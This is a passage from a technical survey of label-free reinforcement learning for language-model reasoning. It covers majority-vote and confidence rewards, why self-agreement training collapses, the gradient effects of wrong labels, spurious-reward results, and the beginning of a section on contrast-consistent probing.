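All of these methods need questions, which people usually write. Huang and colleagues gave PaLM ten GSM8K questions and had it write more in the same style. They kept the new questions on which its answers strongly agreed. Training on these raised single-answer accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% for training on the real questions.

R-Zero, a 2025 method, also trains the question writer. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, trains on the majority answers to them. According to He and colleagues, the proposer earns the most when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and a penalty for repetition keeps it from writing the same problem again and again. A simple reward of this kind is:

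proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|

Here s is the share of the solver's samples that give the majority answer. If four of eight samples agree, the reward is 1, and if all eight agree, it is 0. The reward pushes the proposer toward questions that produce a training signal.

Favoring questions on which the model's answers split evenly also pushes toward unreliable labels. The majority on such questions is slim, and PaLM's majority answers were more often wrong when fewer samples supported them.

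### Distilling a consensus solution

A reward of 1 or 0 says very little about a solution that may run to thousands of tokens. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use the text of an agreed solution instead. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In their method, CANON, both start as the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has read a solution:

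1. Sample 32 solutions to a question and find the majority answer.
2. Among the solutions that reach it, choose the one with the highest average token log-probability.
3. Show this solution to a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, as a reference.
4. Have the teacher compute next-token probabilities at every position of all 32 solutions, including those with other answers.
5. Train the student, which does not see the reference, to match these probabilities.

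The loss at each position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Suppose that at one step of a solution, the student gives "add" and "subtract" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher, which has the reference in its context, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.15 bits, and reducing it moves the student toward "add" at that step. A vote-based reward would only raise or lower the probability of the whole solution.

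Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the 83 questions of the AMC 2023 competition and tested it on the same questions. The last column averages the AMC score with scores on three tests not used in training (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond).

| Method | GPU-hours | AMC | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 1.4 | 66.5% | 43.1% |
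| Preferences from votes | 1.0 | 66.4% | 43.6% |
| TTRL | 8.1 | 70.3% | 45.8% |
| CANON | 1.2 | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| GRPO with gold labels, 60 steps | 6.4 | 71.7% | 46.8% |
| GRPO with gold labels, 180 steps | 19.2 | 79.6% | 49.3% |
| Distillation from gold-checked solutions | 1.2 | 76.9% | 49.7% |

CANON gained more than twice as much as TTRL on AMC in about a seventh of the time, and came within half a point of a teacher whose reference solution had the correct answer. The comparison may be slightly unfair to TTRL, because reinforcement learning with gold labels kept improving long after 60 steps, and it is certainly unfair to preference training, which had only 12 usable pairs from 83 questions.

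Most of the experiments used this Qwen model, but Gkountouras and colleagues also tested six others, some from three other families. The method's weak point is how it chooses the reference. When trained on GPQA, it scored eight points lower than a version whose teacher had gold-checked solutions. Accuracy improved most on questions where the majority answer was right but led narrowly. It fell on questions where the model had been confidently wrong, because the teacher then steered every solution toward the same mistake.

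## Why does training on self-agreement eventually collapse?

The gains from training on agreed answers rarely last through long training. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one run for matching gold labels and another for matching the majority answer among eight samples. On three sets of competition problems, the majority run at first matched or beat the gold-label run. It then collapsed: its accuracy fell while its reward (the average share of samples that match the majority answer) kept rising. A trainer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

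He and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of weight updates per round of sampling for each of five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings for voting, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

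Voting among more samples gives a more reliable pseudo-label, but it made the model collapse sooner. With 32 samples per question the model collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 it collapsed within 220, and with 8 it lasted a full pass through the data. He et al. attribute this to the stronger training signal from a clearer majority. Reusing old votes sped up collapse much more. When the model made 64 small updates from each round of samples, it collapsed within 20 steps because the votes no longer reflected the current model.

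### Short answers and repeated text

The voting and self-certainty rewards degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. The other rewards failed sooner, each in a way that follows from its formula.

The sequence-probability reward favours short responses, and the model learned to write very short ones. Negative entropy and average log-probability are averaged over the tokens, which removes the advantage of brevity but rewards repetition. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 100 tokens of repeated text, each almost certain given the text before it, raises the average to about −0.25 without improving the answer. Models trained on these two rewards filled their responses with repetition. He and colleagues suggest that adjusting for length would probably fix the sequence-probability reward, but average log-probability already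 makes that adjustment, and it failed too.

A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so neither trick raises the reward. A model can still get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### What sharpening predicts

He and colleagues explain these results as sharpening, in which training moves probability toward answers the model already favours. They start from the usual KL-penalised objective, with penalty weight β and reference model M₀. For any fixed reward r, the distribution that maximises this objective is:

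M*(y) = M₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a solution, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With the voting reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is:

p* = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.6, this is 1.63/2.03, or 0.80. The calculation doesn't depend on correctness, so the majority answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.80 whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the right answer's probability falls from at most 0.4 to at most 0.20.

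An actual training step covers only part of this distance. The theorem concerns repeated steps, each using the current model as the new reference. If every step reached its optimum, the probability of the majority answer in the example would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. He et al. prove that this probability converges to 1 if each update makes some minimum amount of progress and the majority answer never changes.

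If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, instead of from a reference that moves, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.80. In practice, penalties are often far too weak for this to help. In experiments by He and colleagues, a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that value the formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰, so even an answer with a narrow lead ends up with nearly all the probability.

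One experiment tested the assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training. It trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer did stay the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. Ordinary training used eight samples per vote. An answer with a probability of 10% usually gets at most one vote out of eight, so the winner can easily change from one step to the next.

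The theorem predicts a plateau rather than a collapse. If every question settled on its initial majority answer, the accuracy of single answers would rise to that of a very large vote by the original model and stay there. But in the collapsing runs, the rewards agreed with the gold labels less and less as training went on, which means the majority answers were getting worse.

In another experiment, He and colleagues took one round of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from it without sampling again. Agreement reached 100%, as the formula predicts for a fixed reward, but accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. The theorem describes each question on its own, so it leaves out the damage that training on some questions can do to answers on others.

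### Why more questions make it worse

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition was also stable, and improved accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024.

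Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each question about 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. With 32 problems, its samples soon agreed almost completely, which left almost no training signal. He et al. propose that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that after 600 steps the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

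*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for why a large set should drag answers in a bad direction, which the difference alone does not explain. A network does not store its answer to each question separately, so some changes to its weights move many answers the same way, for instance toward a favourite number or a particular format. Such a common bias gets a training signal from all the questions, while a change that affects one question gets a signal only from that question.

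Ding works this out for N yes-or-no questions. The log-odds of "yes" on question i are:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is the common bias, and λ sets how strongly the bias affects each answer. If p is the probability of "yes" and each vote uses three samples, the average push on a question's log-odds is proportional to:

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no", so each question moves toward its own majority answer. With a step size of η, the log-odds change at the rate:

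(η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions)

The first term is ordinary sharpening, which slows as N grows because each question comes up less often. The second term is the common bias, and its speed does not depend on N.

Suppose half the questions have log-odds of +0.5 (62% "yes") and half have −0.5 (38% "yes"). Their pushes on the common bias are +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If random noise in the samples then shifts every question by 0.1 toward "yes", to +0.6 and −0.4, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. The bias moves further toward "yes", which increases the imbalance. If the questions had started at +2 and −2 (88% and 12%), the same shift would have produced pushes of +0.076 and −0.084, and the bias would have shrunk. A small shift grows if the model starts out giving its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time (log-odds of about 1.32), and shrinks if it starts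 above that.

Collapse therefore depends on a race. Questions are vulnerable while the model is unsure of them, and sharpening gradually makes it sure. More questions mean slower sharpening, which gives the common bias more time to grow. Ding's estimate of the number of questions at which the bias wins is:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

Here a is the initial size of the log-odds, δ is the size of the random shift that starts the process, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. With a = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, F(a) is 0.058 and the second logarithm is 0.514. The estimate is 4.61/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 900 questions.

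In simulations with the same a and λ, the threshold was about 536. The formula leaves out a constant, and in a simulation δ comes from the sampling noise and is not a number anyone chooses, so the estimate is good only to within a factor of about two. It does better at predicting how the threshold moves:

- Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 cut the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60, roughly the inverse-square relation in the formula.
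- Raising the initial log-odds from 0.15 to 1.1 increased it from 189 to 8,740.
- With initial log-odds of 1.4 or more, no question changed its answer in any of 18 settings, even after much longer training.

In the runs that collapsed, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The vote reward reached 0.999, while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level.

Ding's threshold is close to the range of 128 to 512 that He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 and nobody has measured λ for Qwen. The theory does explain the direction of the effect and He and colleagues' finding that models with more spread-out answers tend to collapse sooner.

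### A test in a small network

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Given six digits, the network predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on correct labels, then on its own majority votes.

One version was an ordinary network. In the other, Ding took the network's output and subtracted its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. The subtraction suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. It also cancels any general preference for "yes" or "no", called a common bias. The network without a common bias never collapsed in 168 runs, with up to 2,048 training questions. When Ding added a strong common bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The ordinary network collapsed more often as the training set grew. In one condition, none of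 six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more.

This is good evidence that a common bias can cause collapse. Ding's attempt to forecast collapse from measurements of the network before it was trained by voting was less successful. The forecasts ranked the runs well by risk, but their average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. They matched the more common outcome in 71% of cases, and always forecasting collapse would have matched it in 73%. For one fairly confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the bias, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

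Part of the error comes from treating the connections between questions as fixed. Sharpening the answer to one question can also sharpen the answers to others, each toward the answer it already favors, which protects against collapse. In one network, this protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 times a question's effect on itself during the first pass through the data. The connections changed much less in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses must have another cause.

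The theory also suggests a remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had settled on a different rule that split the questions evenly and was unrelated to the sums. A shared bias toward "yes" is only one way that training on one question can change the answers to others, and blocking it let another dominate. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which may have many more of these effects.

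### Some models last longer than others

Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5B Qwen model, already trained on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of the run. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and He and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits noisy pseudo-labels faster.

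The Model Collapse Step measures these differences. It is the training step at which the voting reward agrees with the gold-label reward on fewer than 1% of samples. Agreement can fall that low only if nearly every sample matches the majority and nearly every majority is wrong. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. Finding the collapse step for all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs, so it could be a way to choose a base model with less compute.

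This correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models, since in the quick version of the test three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195. The measure also requires gold labels, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none. The training doesn't use them, but the 1% threshold compares the model's rewards with gold-label rewards, so no one can tell when the model has crossed it without having the answers.

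Majority voting looks even more fragile in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Voting produced lasting gains only on mathematics and science, and only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, when its answers had begun to converge on a single output. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting.

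That last finding conflicts with experiments by He and colleagues, in which self-certainty was among the most stable rewards. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and compared the rewards over a single pass through the data, which may explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues also made the task harder for any method based on agreement by keeping only questions that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This removed the questions it always got right, where the majority answer would have been a reliable label, and left the uncertain ones, which are dangerous according to Ding's theory.

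Wrong labels alone do not seem to be enough to cause collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained on gold labels but replaced some of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse once half of them were. A likely reason for Qwen's tolerance is that these wrong labels stayed fixed. A wrong majority answer gains support as the model learns it, and the bias behind it can spread to the labels for other questions. (Training on wrong majority answers can even raise accuracy, for reasons that need separate treatment.)

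Rahman and colleagues trace the difference between the families to how well the model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. Llama often reached correct answers in mathematics through steps that did not justify them, according to a language model that judged the solutions. To test their explanation, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning and then trained it on majority votes, and its accuracy rose on problems outside the training set. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The gains were largest when they first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

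This makes voting work where it had failed, but it relies on external feedback, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer. It also doesn't show how long the gains would last with the larger datasets and longer runs in which other models collapsed.

### A second vote

Other remedies try to improve the pseudo-label itself. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that survive when the model's favourite becomes less attractive:

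1. Sample 16 solutions from the current model.
2. Make a temporary copy of the model, and take one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it has just favoured.
3. Sample 16 more solutions from this copy.
4. Choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two shares.

If an answer has a share of p₀ in the first set and p₁ in the second, the harmonic mean is 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁). Suppose a wrong answer falls from 60% of the first set to 10% of the second, while the right answer makes up 30% of both. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right one 0.30, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label, even though a majority vote on the first set would have picked the wrong one.

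Co-Reward takes one majority vote on the original question and another on a rephrased version, then gives a solution one point for each majority answer it matches. Du and colleagues also tested this method. The table shows average accuracy over eight tests after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | No training | Plain vote | With rephrased questions | Two-stage vote | Gold labels |
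|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

The two-stage vote and rephrasing both helped Llama noticeably, but for the Qwen models the vote added one point or less and rephrasing added almost nothing. The rephrased questions came from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than any of those being trained. A careless paraphrase can also change the correct answer.

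The second vote does not seem to be the main source of the two-stage method's gain. When Du and colleagues used a plain vote but kept the rest of the procedure, Qwen3-8B's average on five of the tests fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. The average fell to 53.4% when they trained on the extra samples at every step instead of only when agreement was high.

More importantly, these experiments provide little evidence about collapse. Du and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, or about 220 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run lasted until about step 1,000. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when both sets of samples share a bias. Rephrasing has this weakness too, because a model that misunderstands a piece of mathematics will usually misunderstand it in any wording.

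### Buying a few gold labels

If wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse, correcting some of them should help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether they do by leaving out every question whose majority answer was wrong, and training stayed stable. Filtering this way requires gold labels for every question, so they looked for a method that needs labels for only 20% of them.

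Training still collapsed when the 20% of questions were chosen at random, and when they were the ones on which the model's answers varied most. Wang and colleagues argue that a label is most useful where it would change the training step most. They measure that change by the distance between the GRPO advantages computed from the gold label and those computed from the majority answer.

In the earlier group of eight answers, five are 34, two are 36 and one is 40. If 34 is correct, the distance is zero and a gold label would add nothing. If none of the three is correct, a gold label would set every advantage to zero, and the distance is 2.8. If 36 is correct, a gold label would reward the two answers that the vote penalized, and the distance rises to 5.3. Gold labels are therefore most valuable for questions where the right answer is present but outvoted.

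Computing this distance requires the gold label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and how its answers split. CARE keeps the majority answer when it seems reliable, obtains a gold label when the predicted distance is large, and discards the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

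| Model | No training | Plain vote | 20% gold, random | 20% gold, CARE | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE recovers more than half of the gap between voting and full gold labels for all three models, and most of it for the largest. But the stated aim is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires additional gold labels.

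Discarding questions matters as well as choosing which ones to label. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that selected questions for labeling by their true distances, which CARE can only estimate, but kept the majority answers as pseudo-labels for all the others. It scored 35.0% with Qwen3-4B, two points below CARE. They then dropped the pseudo-labels from the methods they had compared with CARE and trained only on the fifth of the questions with gold labels. Every method improved, including random selection, so the pseudo-labels for the other four-fifths had done more harm than good.

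## Why can training on wrong majority answers still help?

Training on votes can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many questions must have acquired a new and correct majority answer. Sharpening alone could raise the accuracy of single answers only to that of a large vote by the original model, and TTRL exceeded that limit.

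Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards when it is used as the label. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those from gold labels. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them didn't match the majority answer and correctly earned zero.

This doesn't explain how the model comes to give the right answer more often. Even when most of the rewards are correct, the update raises the probability of the wrong majority answer and lowers that of the right one.

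He et al. ran a more extreme test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They sampled 64 answers per problem and picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems, using majority votes among eight samples. One or two of the majority answers were right at a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 without collapsing.

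He et al. also trained the model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. The highest-reward response was usually wrong, but the model's greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. The two problems they chose for this test were not typical, though. When they had earlier trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, these were the only two whose answers changed from wrong to right. The model was probably already close to answering both correctly, so making it more confident in general may have been enough.

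### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading. Training computes a gradient for each question in a batch, which is a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the model's weights. It then adds up the gradients and updates the weights once. In three models, with batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels matter mainly if many of them change the weights in the same direction.

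Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gold label for every question gives the gradient (1, 0). A batch of 100 questions then gives the update (100, 0). Now suppose the majority answer is wrong on 40 questions, and each of those questions gives either (0.5, 2) or (0.5, −2) instead. The first number is still positive because responses that reach a popular wrong answer can share useful features with correct ones, such as finishing the calculation.

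The first numbers add up to 60 + 20 = 80. If the signs of the second numbers are random, they mostly cancel and typically leave about 2 × √40, or 13. The update (80, 13) points 9° away from the gold update. If all 40 signs are the same, the update is (80, 80), which is 45° away. The share of wrong labels is 40% in both cases, but a larger batch helps only when the signs are random:

| Questions in the batch | Angle from gold, random signs | Angle from gold, same sign |
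|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27° | 45° |
| 100 | 9° | 45° |
| 10,000 | 0.9° | 45° |

Wilson and colleagues call the loss along the gold direction shrinkage and the sideways part misdirection. Let β be the fraction of the gold update that is lost, and R the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is:

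cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

With 100 questions, β is 0.2. If the signs are random, R is 0.13 and the cosine is 0.99. If the signs are all the same, R is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.71. Shrinkage only shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would.

For a batch of B questions, their general result is:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, and s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of a sideways error and a gold gradient. ρ_e is the average alignment between pairs of errors, and ρ_g is the average alignment between pairs of gold gradients. As the batch grows, R shrinks toward zero if ρ_e is zero, but levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) if ρ_e is positive. In the example, that limit is 0.8.

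The gold gradients in the example are identical, so ρ_g is 1. In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was only about 0.02, so the part the gradients share outweighs the rest only in batches of more than about 50 questions. Wilson and colleagues trained with batches of 256.

The result covers errors in directions other than the gold direction, but it doesn't limit how much wrong labels can shrink the component along the gold direction. If they cancelled that component, nothing useful would remain, however well the other errors averaged out.

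### How closely votes match gold labels

Wilson and colleagues tested this account by computing gradients for individual responses and comparing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same samples. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from voting were about as unaligned as the gradients from a random reward.

Even two gold updates point in somewhat different directions when they are computed from different questions, because each includes noise from its questions. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues split the questions into two halves and measured three cosines between updates from opposite halves: X between a vote update and a gold update, Y between the two gold updates, and Z between the two vote updates. The corrected cosine is X/√(YZ). For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.

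| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

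(Noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions with a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. The vote update is estimated to have raised the chance of a correct response on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other questions in the batch.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because a gold label gives no gradient there. A majority vote still gives one when the samples are all wrong but their answers differ. Including these questions barely changed the corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base (0.985), but it raised R for the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75, so real vote updates are noisier than the table suggests.

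Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They flipped some at random, and they flipped the same share by a rule that took rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true gold update:

| Share flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
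| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a correct response earns the reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The average difference between them falls from 1 to 0.4, which makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction. The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up, and at a 30% error rate they turn the update away from the direction gold labels would give.

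Rewarding confidence causes a milder version of this problem because it also favours one kind of response everywhere. For self-certainty, the corrected cosine was 0.90 on the same model and, after adjusting for response length, 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models.

### Why gold training still ends ahead

Training runs that match at each step can still differ overall. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with majority votes, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, voting had raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from gold labels. But maj@64 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with gold labels. Most of the single-answer gain from voting therefore came from sharpening.

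Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After training on majority votes, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, compared with about 7% from the randomness of sampling alone. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the model must have corrected these answers using what it learned from other problems.

Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap with gold training, perhaps because the vote errors share a small component from step to step. Between different steps, these errors had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine measured steps, they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

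The labels also need to come from the current model. At step 20, 33% of the original model's majority answers were correct, close to the 35% for the model in training, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98%. This fits the earlier finding that reusing old votes speeds up collapse.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where a model holds a widely shared misconception. If the model applies the same false rule to hundreds of questions, training on its majority answers will reward the same faulty step each time, and a larger batch won't help. They did not test this in a language model, but the common bias toward "yes" in Ding's small network is an error of this kind. The vote and gold updates may also match only near the start of training. They agree at first for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, yet the model eventually collapsed when He and colleagues trained it on votes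 over a large set of problems.

They also expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until the errors build up. The experiment with 32 wrongly answered problems used all of them at every step, a batch below the threshold of about 50, and the model still improved. The single-problem test had no other questions in the batch to cancel the error. Averaging across a batch can't explain either result, so those gains probably came from a more general change in how the model responds.

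### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward, starting from 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold label | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
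| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, they kept only questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded responses that matched that answer. They suggest that this still helped because many wrong answers come from largely correct reasoning, and because a response has to reach a readable answer to earn the reward.

They trace much of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the coin-toss reward raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.8%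 to 15.2%. Code explains only part of the gain, because the wrong-answer reward worked just as well on MATH-500 when responses containing Python earned nothing.

Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse when trained with the meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on these models and usually saw no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains for Llama.

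It is still unclear how random rewards can improve a model, since right and wrong responses receive the same reward on average. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 but only from 0.01 to 0.012, which favours tokens the model is already likely to choose. In their experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping.

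Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy often rose when the model was trained without it. With random rewards and no clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down around step 150. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But in their formula the average damage exactly equals the benefit that correct rewards would have brought, so there is no net signal. The formula may explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why accuracy rises.

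The model may also have been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem's text, could fill in the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanish on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that an unfamiliar chat format probably lowered the base model's starting score, and that the instruction-tuned version gained little.

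Memorised problems can't be the only cause, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports random-reward training on "questions" made of random tokens. The results for an OLMo-2 model differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This training seems to change how a model responds to such an instruction.

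The gradient analysis does not explain these gains, because a random reward has no average direction and the measured cosine between its update and the gold update stayed near zero at every batch size. Spurious rewards also do not explain why vote updates match gold updates so closely in Llama models. But they make TTRL's rise in maj@64 harder to interpret, because the same Qwen model gained 21.4 points from random rewards. In their own training runs, Wilson and colleagues also used only a Qwen model, and they compared votes with gold labels but not with a random reward.

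## Can a model label a whole dataset by making the labels fit together?

Suppose a model always answers "yes" to both "Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?" and "Is 9.9 larger than 9.11?" Each majority vote is unanimous, but one of the answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without a gold label. Some methods use such conflicts to choose answers for a whole set of questions at once.

### Searching the activations for consistency

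Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It ignores the answers the model writes and reads its internal activations with a probe, which is a small linear classifier. The method needs only a list of yes-or-no questions:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
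2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true.

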